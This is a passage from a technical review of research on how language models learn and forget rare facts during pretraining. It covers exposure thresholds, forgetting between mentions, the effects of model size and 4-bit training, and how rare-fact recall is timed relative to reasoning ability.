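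Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, avoided the problem with whole-collection totals by searching the batches that two OLMo models had been trained on by each of eight checkpoints. They tested whether a single linear transformation could convert, for example, the model's representation of any country into that of its largest city. In the 7B model, such transformations worked consistently once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 4,000 for the 1B model. These thresholds held whether a relation reached them early or late in training, which suggests that exposures matter more than the number of tokens processed.

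Models can recall facts that appear less often in training than these figures. OLMo 7B placed 84% of stars in the right constellation when given five examples in the prompt, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does this.

### Learning times of tokens and facts

The most detailed timings are for single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text in English and Chinese, including books, papers and code. At successive checkpoints, they recorded its loss on each token of a fixed set of validation text. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on an individual token typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off again. They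 described each drop with an S-curve:

loss(*t*) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ × (*t* − *t*₀))]

The midpoint *t*₀ is the token's learning time, and λ sets how suddenly its loss drops. The median drop was about 0.8, which more than doubles a token's probability. The model learned most tokens early, with a long tail of tokens learned later. The same token's loss fell at a similar point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend mainly on the text.

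Models learned common tokens earlier on average than rare ones, and they learned tokens later if those tokens depended on a longer stretch of preceding text. When the researchers used these measurements to give more weight to passages with many tokens due to be learned at that stage of training, validation loss fell 11% faster.

This fits the idea that rarer material is learned later, but a rare token is not the same as a rare fact. "Crane" is a common word, and a model may learn to predict it in sentences about birds or building sites long before it connects the name with the Elmsby organ. The S-curve also allows only one main change per token, so it would not show when a model forgot a token and relearned it.

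*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines a fact's acquisition time as the first checkpoint after which the right answer's margin stays above a fixed threshold. For three small Pythia models, counts of single words and two- and three-word sequences in the training text explained 78–79% of the variation in these margins over training. The counts predicted acquisition time less well, with typical errors between 0.77 and 0.96 on a logarithmic scale. Assigning the same time to every fact gave errors of 0.98, 1.04 and 2.20 for the three models.

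### Rare facts learned and frequent facts forgotten

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against a simple link between a fact's frequency and when it is learned. Gottesman and colleagues labelled English Wikipedia with the people, places and things it mentions, then trained models of up to one billion parameters on it. A search for the phrase "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". The researchers caught many of these by combining Wikipedia's own links with an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The resulting index found more correct mentions than text searches did for 66–80% of the entities they checked.

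They tested the 1B model every 20,000 steps, or about 650 million tokens, on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. For each interval, they looked at the facts whose subject and answer had appeared in the same passage of that interval's training data. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of the interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse.

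The model was more likely to learn frequent facts than rare ones. But it learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten passages, and it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. The share of facts learned was highest in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

Part of the explanation is that the study counts mentions separately for each interval, so a fact with three mentions in the latest interval may have had many more in earlier ones. The model has also learned far more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, so it can forget more of them.

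Text searches can miss paraphrases, which could make some facts look rarer than they are. That is less likely here because the index was built to catch paraphrases. The wording of mentions may still matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of passages that named both entities explicitly. For the rarest facts, all the mentions were explicit whether or not the model answered correctly.

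When a fact is learned also depends on the type of relation. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. A question about someone's religion has few plausible answers, and other details about the person may point to the right one. A model can therefore get such a fact right after very few exposures, or none, and get it wrong later when its general guess changes.

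When a fact appears in training may explain why the last interval was the most productive. Facts in that interval had little time to fade before the test, and the low learning rate would have protected them from later updates. Gottesman and colleagues did not move the same facts to different points in training, so they could not separate the effects of timing from those of the facts themselves.

Whether a model answers correctly at a single checkpoint is a noisy measure of whether it has learned a fact. *LensLapse* (2026) tracks a prompt whose right answer is "Tokyo" across 38 checkpoints of one model. "Tokyo" first became the most probable next word at step 8,000, but it ranked first at only ten checkpoints and was not first for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. The word "the" gained probability in the middle of training, which suggests that the model was switching to another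 way of continuing the sentence. A test that accepts only the top answer would count this as forgetting, even though Tokyo is a common subject.

### From exposures to dates

Suppose that only the number of exposures matters, that a model can recall a fact after 40 of them, and that each fact's mentions are spread evenly through the run. The figure of 40 is illustrative, and real requirements vary widely. The model can then recall a fact with *n* mentions after 40 ÷ *n* of the run. With 400 mentions, this happens after 10% of the run, and with 50 mentions after 80%. With 20 mentions it never happens, although a run twice as long on similar text would just be enough. Random shuffling shifts these times somewhat, typically by about six percentage points for the fact with 50 mentions.

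The calculation also shows why a model might seem to learn nearly everything early on one test and keep learning to the end on another. Smith and colleagues estimated that the frequency of scholarly concepts is proportional to their rank raised to the power −1.23. If facts follow the same pattern, the number of facts with at least *n* mentions is proportional to *n* raised to the power −0.81. After a tenth of the run, the model would then know about 15% of all the facts it ever learns, and after half the run it would know 57%. A test of well-known facts would miss most of the learning in the second half.

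To account for forgetting, the table below applies the forgetting curve from the organ example to a training run of two trillion tokens. The gain from each exposure fades, and the last column gives the largest total these gains can reach at any point, as a multiple of the gain from one fresh exposure.

| Mentions | Gap between mentions | Recall if 40 exposures are enough | Largest combined gain with forgetting |
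|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 billion tokens | after 2% of the run | 12 |
| 400 | 5 billion tokens | after 10% | 3 |
| 50 | 40 billion tokens | after 80% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 100 billion tokens | never | 1.0 |

With this much forgetting, none of the four facts ever has the benefit of 40 fresh exposures at once. Whether the model learns a fact then depends on how often it appears, and the total number of mentions is a poor guide. Each fact reaches its highest level within about 105 billion tokens, the learnability threshold used in the example, and stays there however long the run continues. This could be another reason English recall plateaus early. But as the learning rate falls, gains last longer, so some rarer facts could become recallable near the end of the run. The forgetting curve is uncertain at these distances, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers.

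Clustered mentions can make a model learn a fact earlier or later than evenly spread ones would. If all 50 mentions come from a specialist collection that developers add in the last 5% of the run, the fortieth exposure comes after 99% of the run instead of 80%, but the model has little time to forget the fact. If the collection appears only at the start, the model might recall the fact after 4% of the run but lose it by the end. Mentions in real data cluster less neatly, but one long article may mention a fact several times within a single training sequence, and counting documents would record the article only once.

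Repeating the training data makes a model learn facts earlier. If developers train on the same text four times, a fact with 20 mentions gets 80 exposures, and in the simple model it becomes recallable halfway through training. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because models tend to forget repeated wording faster than varied wording.

### Whether further training rescues rare facts

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether training a finished model further on documents about obscure subjects would fill the gaps in its knowledge. They used 100 people and places, half of them frequent and half infrequent in OLMo's training data. They collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about these subjects and replaced each with its latest version, which contained new facts in a familiar style. They then trained OLMo 7B and two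 Llama models on the pages for ten epochs (complete passes through the text). After each epoch, they asked the models ten questions about every subject and counted a subject as acquired if its average score reached 60%.

The models' predictions of the text improved throughout, but their factual recall rose and fell. They repeatedly learned and then lost facts about the frequent subjects. They learned little about the infrequent ones, and recall for several of these never reached 60% in any model. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that a model's earlier exposure to a subject strongly determines whether it can learn new facts about that subject.

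The average scores are less discouraging. At OLMo's best checkpoint, average recall had risen by 7 percentage points to 56% for frequent subjects and by 9 points to 42% for infrequent ones. The two groups also gained about equally in the Llama models. Because the infrequent subjects started lower, a similar gain took fewer of them past the 60% mark. Further training seems to have helped both groups modestly without closing the gap between them.

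When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, OLMo's recall for infrequent subjects rose to 61%, so the problem was not that the pages lacked the answers. More repetition did not help. The researchers trained the smallest Llama model for 100 epochs on just the main page for each subject. Its recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth epochs, then fell to 20–23%, and its scores on unrelated tests also dropped.

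The study tested further training using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and applied it only to part of the attention layers. It left the feed-forward layers fixed, though they seem to hold most factual associations, so training all the weights might work better. But the choice of subjects made the test easier, because even the "infrequent" ones appeared in at least 1,000 documents in the original data, far more than most long-tail facts do.

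*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracks a model during finetuning as it learns the identifier codes of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease. At any given point in the finetuning, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to acquire a code if it had shown latent knowledge of it beforehand. It also learned codes faster if they appeared more often in the biomedical literature, but the frequency of the medical term itself had no significant effect. This suggests that a model that sees a fact too few times in pretraining to answer correctly can still learn it more easily later.

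## How model size and training settings change which rare facts are learned

A larger model learns more rare facts than a smaller one from the same text, and this holds well beyond the 12 billion parameters of the largest Pythia model. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation counts of real papers that models had cited correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version.

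A larger model learns more from each exposure, but that alone would only make it learn faster. A small model also seems unable to learn some rare material however long it trains, because common material takes up the capacity that the rare material would need.

### Which features a small model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

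loss = *L*₀ + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

The other letters are constants. With unlimited data, the last term vanishes but *A* ÷ *N*^α remains. If the formula still holds at that limit, a small model has some loss that no amount of data can remove. This raises the question of which parts of the text that loss comes from.

To find out, Huang and colleagues trained a simplified network on 32 invented prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, and the network's width limits how many features it can represent. They define a feature's utility as

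utility = frequency of the task × reduction in that task's loss from learning the feature

In this network, the average loss equals the total utility of the features it has not learned. The lowest possible loss therefore comes from keeping the features with the highest utility, as many as will fit. Suppose there are three tasks with one feature each, and the network has room for two:

| Task | Share of examples | Loss removed per example | Utility |
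|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 5% | 4 | 0.20 |

The network learns A and B, which leaves an average loss of 0.20. Learning C instead of B would leave 0.50, even though learning C reduces loss the most per example. If C's share rose to 15% and A's fell by the same amount, C's utility would be 0.60 and the network would learn it instead of B. A wider network might have room for C as well, but not necessarily as its third feature. For example, if task A had a second feature that removed 0.4 per example, that feature's utility would be 0.28, and the network would learn it before C.

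Longer training does not change the ranking, because a task's utility depends on its share of the examples, not on how many examples there are. When Huang and colleagues trained the simplified networks for a million steps, ten times the usual number, the networks still did not learn the tasks that had not fitted.

A rare fact, such as who built the Elmsby organ, is much like task C. Learning it greatly reduces the loss on one sentence, but that sentence almost never appears in the training data.

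Smith and colleagues instead propose that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another, making rare ones hard to retrieve. In their account, extra parameters reduce this interference. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The distinction matters to testers because a better prompt might recover a weakly stored fact but not one the model never stored.

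### How common text undoes rare learning

The competition takes place through a series of small training updates, not through a calculation of which option has the highest utility. The gradient of a batch determines which weight changes would most quickly reduce the loss on that batch. Gradient interference occurs when the changes for one kind of text undo the changes for another.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that can align with either a common task or a rare one. Suppose one example of the rare task turns the neuron by a small angle θ₀. After *G* further steps on the common task alone, the angle that remains is about

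θ₀ × e^(−2η*G*)

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, 82% of the turn is left after 10 steps, 14% after 100 and practically none after 1,000. The next rare example then has to start again. This is a steeper decline than the logarithmic one that Chang and colleagues measured in OLMo, where the many weights involved may not all face the same competition.

Width helps a model learn rare tasks because a common task changes the weights only while the model still makes errors on it. A wide network learns the common features almost completely, so their gradients become weak and the network retains what it learned about the rare task until the next example. In one test, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each such batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks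 retained enough to keep improving.

If interference is a major cause, protecting some weights from unrelated text should improve recall of rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested this by adding banks of parameters, each trained only on documents about similar topics. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the right atomic number for 17% of the chemical elements mentioned least often in its training data, compared with 83% when the memory banks were added. The parameters loaded for any one question increased the model's size by about 10%, but they came from a much larger store, so extra capacity probably explains part of the improvement.

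### Rare tasks in OLMo

Huang and colleagues then tested their account in ordinary pretraining. They trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, or about 50,000 steps, and inserted examples of two invented tasks. For each task, they took 100 random words and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two words are followed by a label that indicates whether the first has the lower number. In the addition task, two words are followed by a third whose number is the sum of theirs, ignoring hundreds. They left half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training, so a model could only do well on those pairs by working out the numbering.

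Task frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions. Within a run, models learned tasks in order of frequency, and two arithmetic tasks that occur naturally in the training text fit the same order.

The effect of model size depended on how many comparison examples each batch contained. With 10 to 100 per batch, models of every size had about the same task loss at a given loss on general text, though larger models reached that point with less data. With one per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another as their task loss levelled off, while the larger models kept improving. Larger models also did better at this frequency for the same amount of compute.

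To isolate forgetting, the researchers held the total number of examples constant and varied their spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the task loss. This is direct evidence that total exposure alone does not determine how well a model learns something.

The gradient measurements support the same conclusion. The researchers picked the neurons most important to the comparison task and measured how closely each batch's gradient matched the direction that would most improve the task. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In batches containing the task, the average was 0.08 for the 1B model and 0.04 for the 300M model. In batches of ordinary text alone, the 1B model's gradient was almost unrelated to the task, with an average of 0.00008 and a spread of 0.02.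 The 20M model's average was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing the weights the task relied on.

The inserted items are small tasks, so they are only partly comparable to rare facts. Every example of the comparison task gives evidence about the same hidden order, whereas the Elmsby parish history gives evidence about hardly any other fact. "Rare" also means something different here, since even one example every ten batches adds up to about 5,000 examples over a full run. The experiments show how model size and frequency interact, but not how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact.

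### Thresholds in model size and data share

The clearest thresholds for learning facts come from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies, each with five details about a person, into a large collection of educational web pages and trained Pythia models from scratch on the mixture. They varied the model's size and the mixing ratio, the share of the text made up of biographies.

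A 70M model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 people in the biographies, gave these results:

| Share of biographies in the text | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% (the level of guessing) |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

At a fixed share, recall likewise stayed near zero in models below a certain size and rose quickly past 60% in models above it. This threshold size was larger when the share was smaller.

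Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the researchers extended the run to 512 billion tokens. The 70M model had by then trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. It was large enough to hold the information, since it recalled 87% of the details when biographies made up 80% of the text. In the biography-only experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau ended after a roughly constant number of exposures per person. When web text competes with the biographies, repeated exposure no longer seems to guarantee that the plateau will end.

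Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as a knapsack of limited capacity. One unit of capacity spent on a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. Spent on web text, it reduces the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows. If the loss on web text falls with model size *M* as *M*^(−α), the benefit of one more unit falls as *M*^(−α−1). A fact becomes worth storing when its frequency exceeds that benefit, so

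threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ *M*^(α+1)

The utility argument predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size, with exponent α + 1. Loss on web text gave an estimate of 1.28 for this exponent, and direct measurement using biographies of widely varying frequency gave 1.15. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity a real subject needed for reliable recall also generally fell as a power of model size, though the slope differed between families.

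The theory implies that discarding some facts can increase the number a model learns, because the rest then appear more often. When details about 1.28 million people made up 20% of the training data, a 410M model recalled 0.4% of them. When the researchers kept only 56% of the people and left the 20% share unchanged, the model recalled 40% of the details in the full set. When they kept 62.5%, recall was only 1.2%. Stating facts more compactly can have a similar effect. For real Wikipedia biographies, adding compact versions of the key details, equal to 30% of the original length, multiplied the number of learned facts by about 20.

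Recall changes so abruptly partly because all the biographies are equally frequent and equally hard, so they cross the threshold together. In natural text, each fact has its own threshold, so average recall would rise smoothly. Batch size had a large effect on forgetting in OLMo but made little difference over the fourfold range that Gu and colleagues tried.

### The exposure multiplier

Some training settings slow the learning of rare facts without any obvious sign of a problem. One is doing the multiplications in training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as developers increasingly do to save money. Lu and Zhang (2026) studied this setting in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They trained small models on invented biographies that appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, then plotted recall against the number of exposures for each format.

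The exposure multiplier is the factor by which the 4-bit model needs more exposures to reach the same recall. If the 16-bit model recalls half the facts after 20 exposures and the 4-bit model needs 30, the multiplier at that level is 1.5. Lu and Zhang average the gap over recall levels ℓ from 20% to 80%, on a logarithmic scale:

multiplier = 2^(mean over ℓ of [log₂ exposures needed in 4-bit − log₂ exposures needed in 16-bit])

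With NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, the multiplier was 1.32 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50) when the models trained on biographies alone, and 1.52 (1.35 to 1.71) when the biographies made up 7% of a billion tokens of web text. The final losses differed by only about 0.5% and 2%, respectively. Part of the gap comes from using 4-bit arithmetic during the test, since the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30 when the researchers tested both models with 16-bit arithmetic.

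In web text, both models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100, so the multiplier applies only to the long-tail facts that these models could learn.

Training in NVFP4 impairs learning partly because rounding adds noise to the gradients. Adam, the optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Noise inflates this estimate, so each exposure changes the weights less, and more of that change is noise. The researchers separated the two effects using artificial noise at twice the NVFP4 level. The smaller steps mattered less as training went on, while the larger share of noise accounted for about two thirds of the final impairment. Raising the learning rate to compensate for the smaller steps did not help with either the artificial noise or NVFP4.

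Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training was too late to help with many facts. Among facts with at most eight exposures, those seen only before the switch kept the whole deficit. Those seen only after it still kept about half, which suggests that the earlier training had made the model slower to learn. The optimizer may matter too. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learns rare associations better than Adam.

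### Why average loss hides the delay

Lu and Zhang give a formula for how much a delay in learning shows up in the loss. Let *x* be the base-2 logarithm of a fact's number of exposures, *q*(*x*) the share of facts with that number, and *L*(*x*) the loss on the words that state such a fact. Suppose a training method delays all learning by δ on this scale, so that its multiplier is 2^δ. If the validation text mentions facts as often as the training text does, then

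increase in loss = Σ *q*(*x*) 2^*x* [*L*(*x* − δ) − *L*(*x*)] ÷ Σ *q*(*x*) 2^*x*

The factor 2^*x* is the number of exposures, so a fact seen 256 times gets 256 times the weight of a fact seen once. But the model has already learned the more frequent fact, so a delay hardly changes the loss on it.

In the biography-only experiment, the nine groups of facts were the same size. Facts seen once, twice or four times made up a third of the facts but only 1.4% (7 ÷ 511) of the mentions. Under 4-bit training, the loss on these facts rose by 0.67 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.07 for facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 with every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when weighted by mentions. Including the words that all biographies share diluted the increase further, to 0.5% of the total loss.

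Loss on ordinary validation text reveals even less, because the text may not mention a given rare fact at all. Developers who judge a repair by loss can therefore overestimate how well it works. An adaptation of NVIDIA's published 4-bit recipe closed 60% of the loss gap on biographies but only 42% of the gap in exposures needed to learn a fact, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Learned later or not at all

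Model size and a fact's share of the training text largely determine whether a model learns the fact at all. If the combination of the two falls below a threshold, even thousands of exposures may not be enough. For facts well above the threshold, a larger model or a larger share mainly makes learning happen earlier. Low numerical precision and a very low learning rate mostly delay learning rather than prevent it. The spacing between exposures can also determine whether a fact is learned, if the gaps are long enough for the model to lose what it gained.

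However, a delay can become a permanent gap because training ends. In the earlier illustration, a model recalls a fact after 40 exposures. With a multiplier of 1.5, it needs 60. A fact with 400 mentions then becomes recallable after 15% of the run instead of 10%, which hardly matters. A fact with 50 mentions would have become recallable after 80% of the run. With the multiplier, the run ends before the model reaches the 60 exposures it needs.

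### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those the public uses. Lu and Zhang used at most 97 million parameters and a billion tokens, and Huang and colleagues used at most 4 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained it on only a billion tokens.

Results from a larger model allow a rough check of their scaling rule. At a share of 30%, where the 70M model began to learn, each biography appeared about once every 107 million tokens. With an exponent of 1.15, the threshold for a 7B model would be one exposure every 21 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found a cut-off for English facts in OLMo 7B of 108 documents in about two trillion tokens, or one every 19 billion. The method is too rough to expect such close agreement, since many of those documents may not state the fact, but the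 result suggests that the rule gives the right order of magnitude over a hundredfold increase in size. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same rule gives one exposure every 6.5 trillion tokens, or two or three mentions in a run of 15 trillion, but no experiment described here supports extrapolating that far.

Direct tests of large models also show that knowledge of rare facts increases with model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters used per token. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of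 the same size. Li sorted the questions partly by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those where a weaker model beat a stronger one, so some of the relationship with size comes from this process.

In the most obscure tier, a tenfold increase in model size added only about two points, and the strongest models scored 22–28%, partly by guessing. Smith and colleagues found a similar gap in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its references scored 0.90 for quality on climate change but 0.43 on a topic with 32 published works. Their formula implies that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic. The similar forecast by Kandpal and colleagues failed, which is a reason to doubt the 50 trillion figure but not the gap.

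In frontier models, it is probably still true that frequency affects which facts are learned, that larger models have an advantage, and that average loss is a poor guide. The exact thresholds and the size of the 4-bit penalty may differ. A small model's failure to learn something is especially weak evidence that a larger one will fail too. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model just below the threshold recalled almost nothing, while a somewhat larger one trained on the same mixture recalled most of the biographies.

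## Whether rare facts arrive after general reasoning

Models probably learn simple reasoning before most rare facts, but harder reasoning often develops late in pretraining or in the stages after it. Models also don't seem to need much reasoning ability to learn a rare fact. Because the evidence doesn't support a consistent order, a developer probably can't rely on stopping a training run partway to get a capable model without the rare knowledge.

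### What to compare

A good test of reasoning, such as multi-step arithmetic or a logic puzzle, puts all the necessary information in the prompt, so a model can't fail for lack of knowledge. A good test of rare-fact recall asks directly about an obscure subject and needs no inference. PopQA, which Gottesman and colleagues used, comes fairly close. Many popular tests mix reasoning and recall. A model's score on the exam questions in MMLU can rise because the model has learned more facts, reasons better or has learned to answer by letter.

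The threshold for passing matters as much as the test. These invented scores show how it can reverse the order:

| Tokens | Reasoning test | Rare-fact test |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 500 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 21% |
| 2 trillion | 65% | 23% |
| 4 trillion | 80% | 25% |

If learning is defined as scoring 50%, the model learns to reason after a trillion tokens and never learns the rare facts. If it is defined as reaching 80% of the final score, the model learns the rare facts after a trillion tokens (scoring 21%, with 20% required) but learns to reason only after two trillion (scoring 65%, with 64% required).

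Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real checkpoints in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters on 91 short tasks, up to the first trillion tokens of training. When passing a task meant reaching 50% accuracy, the models acquired the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between models (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation fell to 0.53 when passing meant reaching half of a model's own best score. The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach half of its low best score early in training without being able to do the task.

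The format of a question also affects when a model appears to have learned a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model stored each fact once for all purposes, a fact it could supply in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. This did not hold in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check. Facts that the model could produce in its own words or fill into a blank usually appeared in the other formats too, but the reverse was less reliable, so a model that picks the right option may still be unable to name the answer.

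### The case for reasoning first

The main argument that rare facts arrive later is that they appear in training data far less often than general patterns of reasoning. If a simple pattern of inference appears once every million tokens and a model needs 10,000 examples to learn it, the model will learn it after 10 billion tokens. A fact that appears once every 40 billion tokens and needs 40 exposures takes 1.6 trillion. The model learns the pattern 160 times sooner, even though it needs 250 times as many examples. Recipes, legal judgments and football reports also all contain "if this, then that" steps, whereas a model can learn who built Elmsby's church organ only from text about Elmsby.

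Some general abilities appear very early. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using the earlier part of a text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's main run. "Induction heads" formed at the same time. These are attention components that find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Much of a model's later ability to learn from examples in a prompt depends on this copying, though it is not reasoning in any demanding sense.

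In the tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, models generally learned to copy first, then to do simple operations on letters and words, find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Simple logic came next, followed by basic world knowledge (capitals and currencies), and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Capitals and currencies are common facts, so if simple logic comes before them, it should come before most rare facts too. Each logic test has only 12 questions, many of them true-or-false, so a model could pass one early by luck. But the order was almost as consistent across models when passing required 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row.

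*LensLapse* reports a similar order for a few hand-picked examples from one model. The model completed a line of code correctly by step 1,000 and common idioms by steps 2,000 to 3,000. The "Tokyo" fact described above came later, and "Washington", the answer to another factual prompt, did not rank first until step 32,000. Grammar and factual knowledge also developed differently from each other in the five Romanian models in *Neurograf v1* (2026). The models' quiz scores sometimes fell by several percentage points while their general predictions kept improving, and the smallest models stayed far behind the largest despite training on a lot of text.

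None of these studies tracks both reasoning and the recall of truly rare facts. They provide evidence that models learn simple skills early, and the previous sections give good reason to expect that models learn rare facts later, but the comparison between the two is indirect.

### Hard reasoning can come late

Models can learn common facts early in training, but some reasoning about those facts takes much longer to develop. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. To answer properly, a model has to recall something about the size of both countries and compare them.

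The researchers inferred the model's method from its choices. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the chosen country from three things: which country the model had seen more often in training, which country the question named first, and the true ratio of the areas. They then removed each predictor in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. Early checkpoints tended to favour the more frequently mentioned country, which in this example is France. Later ones favoured the country in a particular position in the question. The true areas became important only after about 400 billion tokens in the 32B model and about a trillion in the 13B model, and they never became important in the 1B and 7B models.

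Examples of a reasoning skill can be rare in the training data too. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on web text plus sentences that compared countries correctly. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models never learned to compare countries. At 0.1% they began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. They also learned sooner when the text mentioned all countries about equally often. The added sentences had the same wording as the test, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. Still, the threshold resembles those other researchers have found for facts.

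A model can fail at such comparisons because it doesn't know the areas well enough or because it can't compare them. An experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) rules out the first cause by stating every fact in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, and three more each identify another person born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of these other people, without writing out intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

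Even after a trillion tokens, the 8B transformers scored only about 50% when they had to combine two short statements, and the smaller models scored close to guessing. Most of the 8B models' advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet every model scored at least 99.1% when a single sentence in the prompt gave the answer directly, and the ordinary 8B transformer already scored 60.6% on MMLU. It had learned many facts before it could reliably combine two statements.

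This test is hard because the model can't write down the intermediate name. If it could, the question would become two easy ones. But the test shows that "reasoning" covers abilities that models acquire at very different times, and some models never acquire the later ones.

Reasoning can also get worse during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 32B checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than the one from 4.9 trillion. A model may therefore fail a reasoning test after first passing it at an earlier checkpoint, just as it may recall a fact at one checkpoint and fail to at the next.

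### Knowledge that varies between years

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, looked for a way to study the timing of knowledge without counting mentions, since text searches miss facts expressed in other words. They used eight models with four billion parameters each. The models had the same design and training method, but each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. The researchers measured each model's loss on a question followed by its correct answer, then calculated

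variability score = standard deviation of the eight losses ÷ mean of the eight losses

The researchers scored 16,239 questions from six multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense by how much the year of the training data affects how well a model predicts each question. They divided the questions into low-, medium- and high-variability groups with similar text lengths, then tracked accuracy on each group across checkpoints of six other models, including versions of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM3. They adjusted accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 100.

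At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, models scored about the same on high- and low-variability questions. In the second half of the checkpoints, scores on high-variability questions rose faster on average, by an extra 2.0 points for every tenfold increase in training tokens. At the end, models scored higher on high-variability questions in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and test. The average gap was 7.3 points (95% interval 5.5 to 9.2), ranging from 1.7 points on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and common sense, to 16.1 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks.

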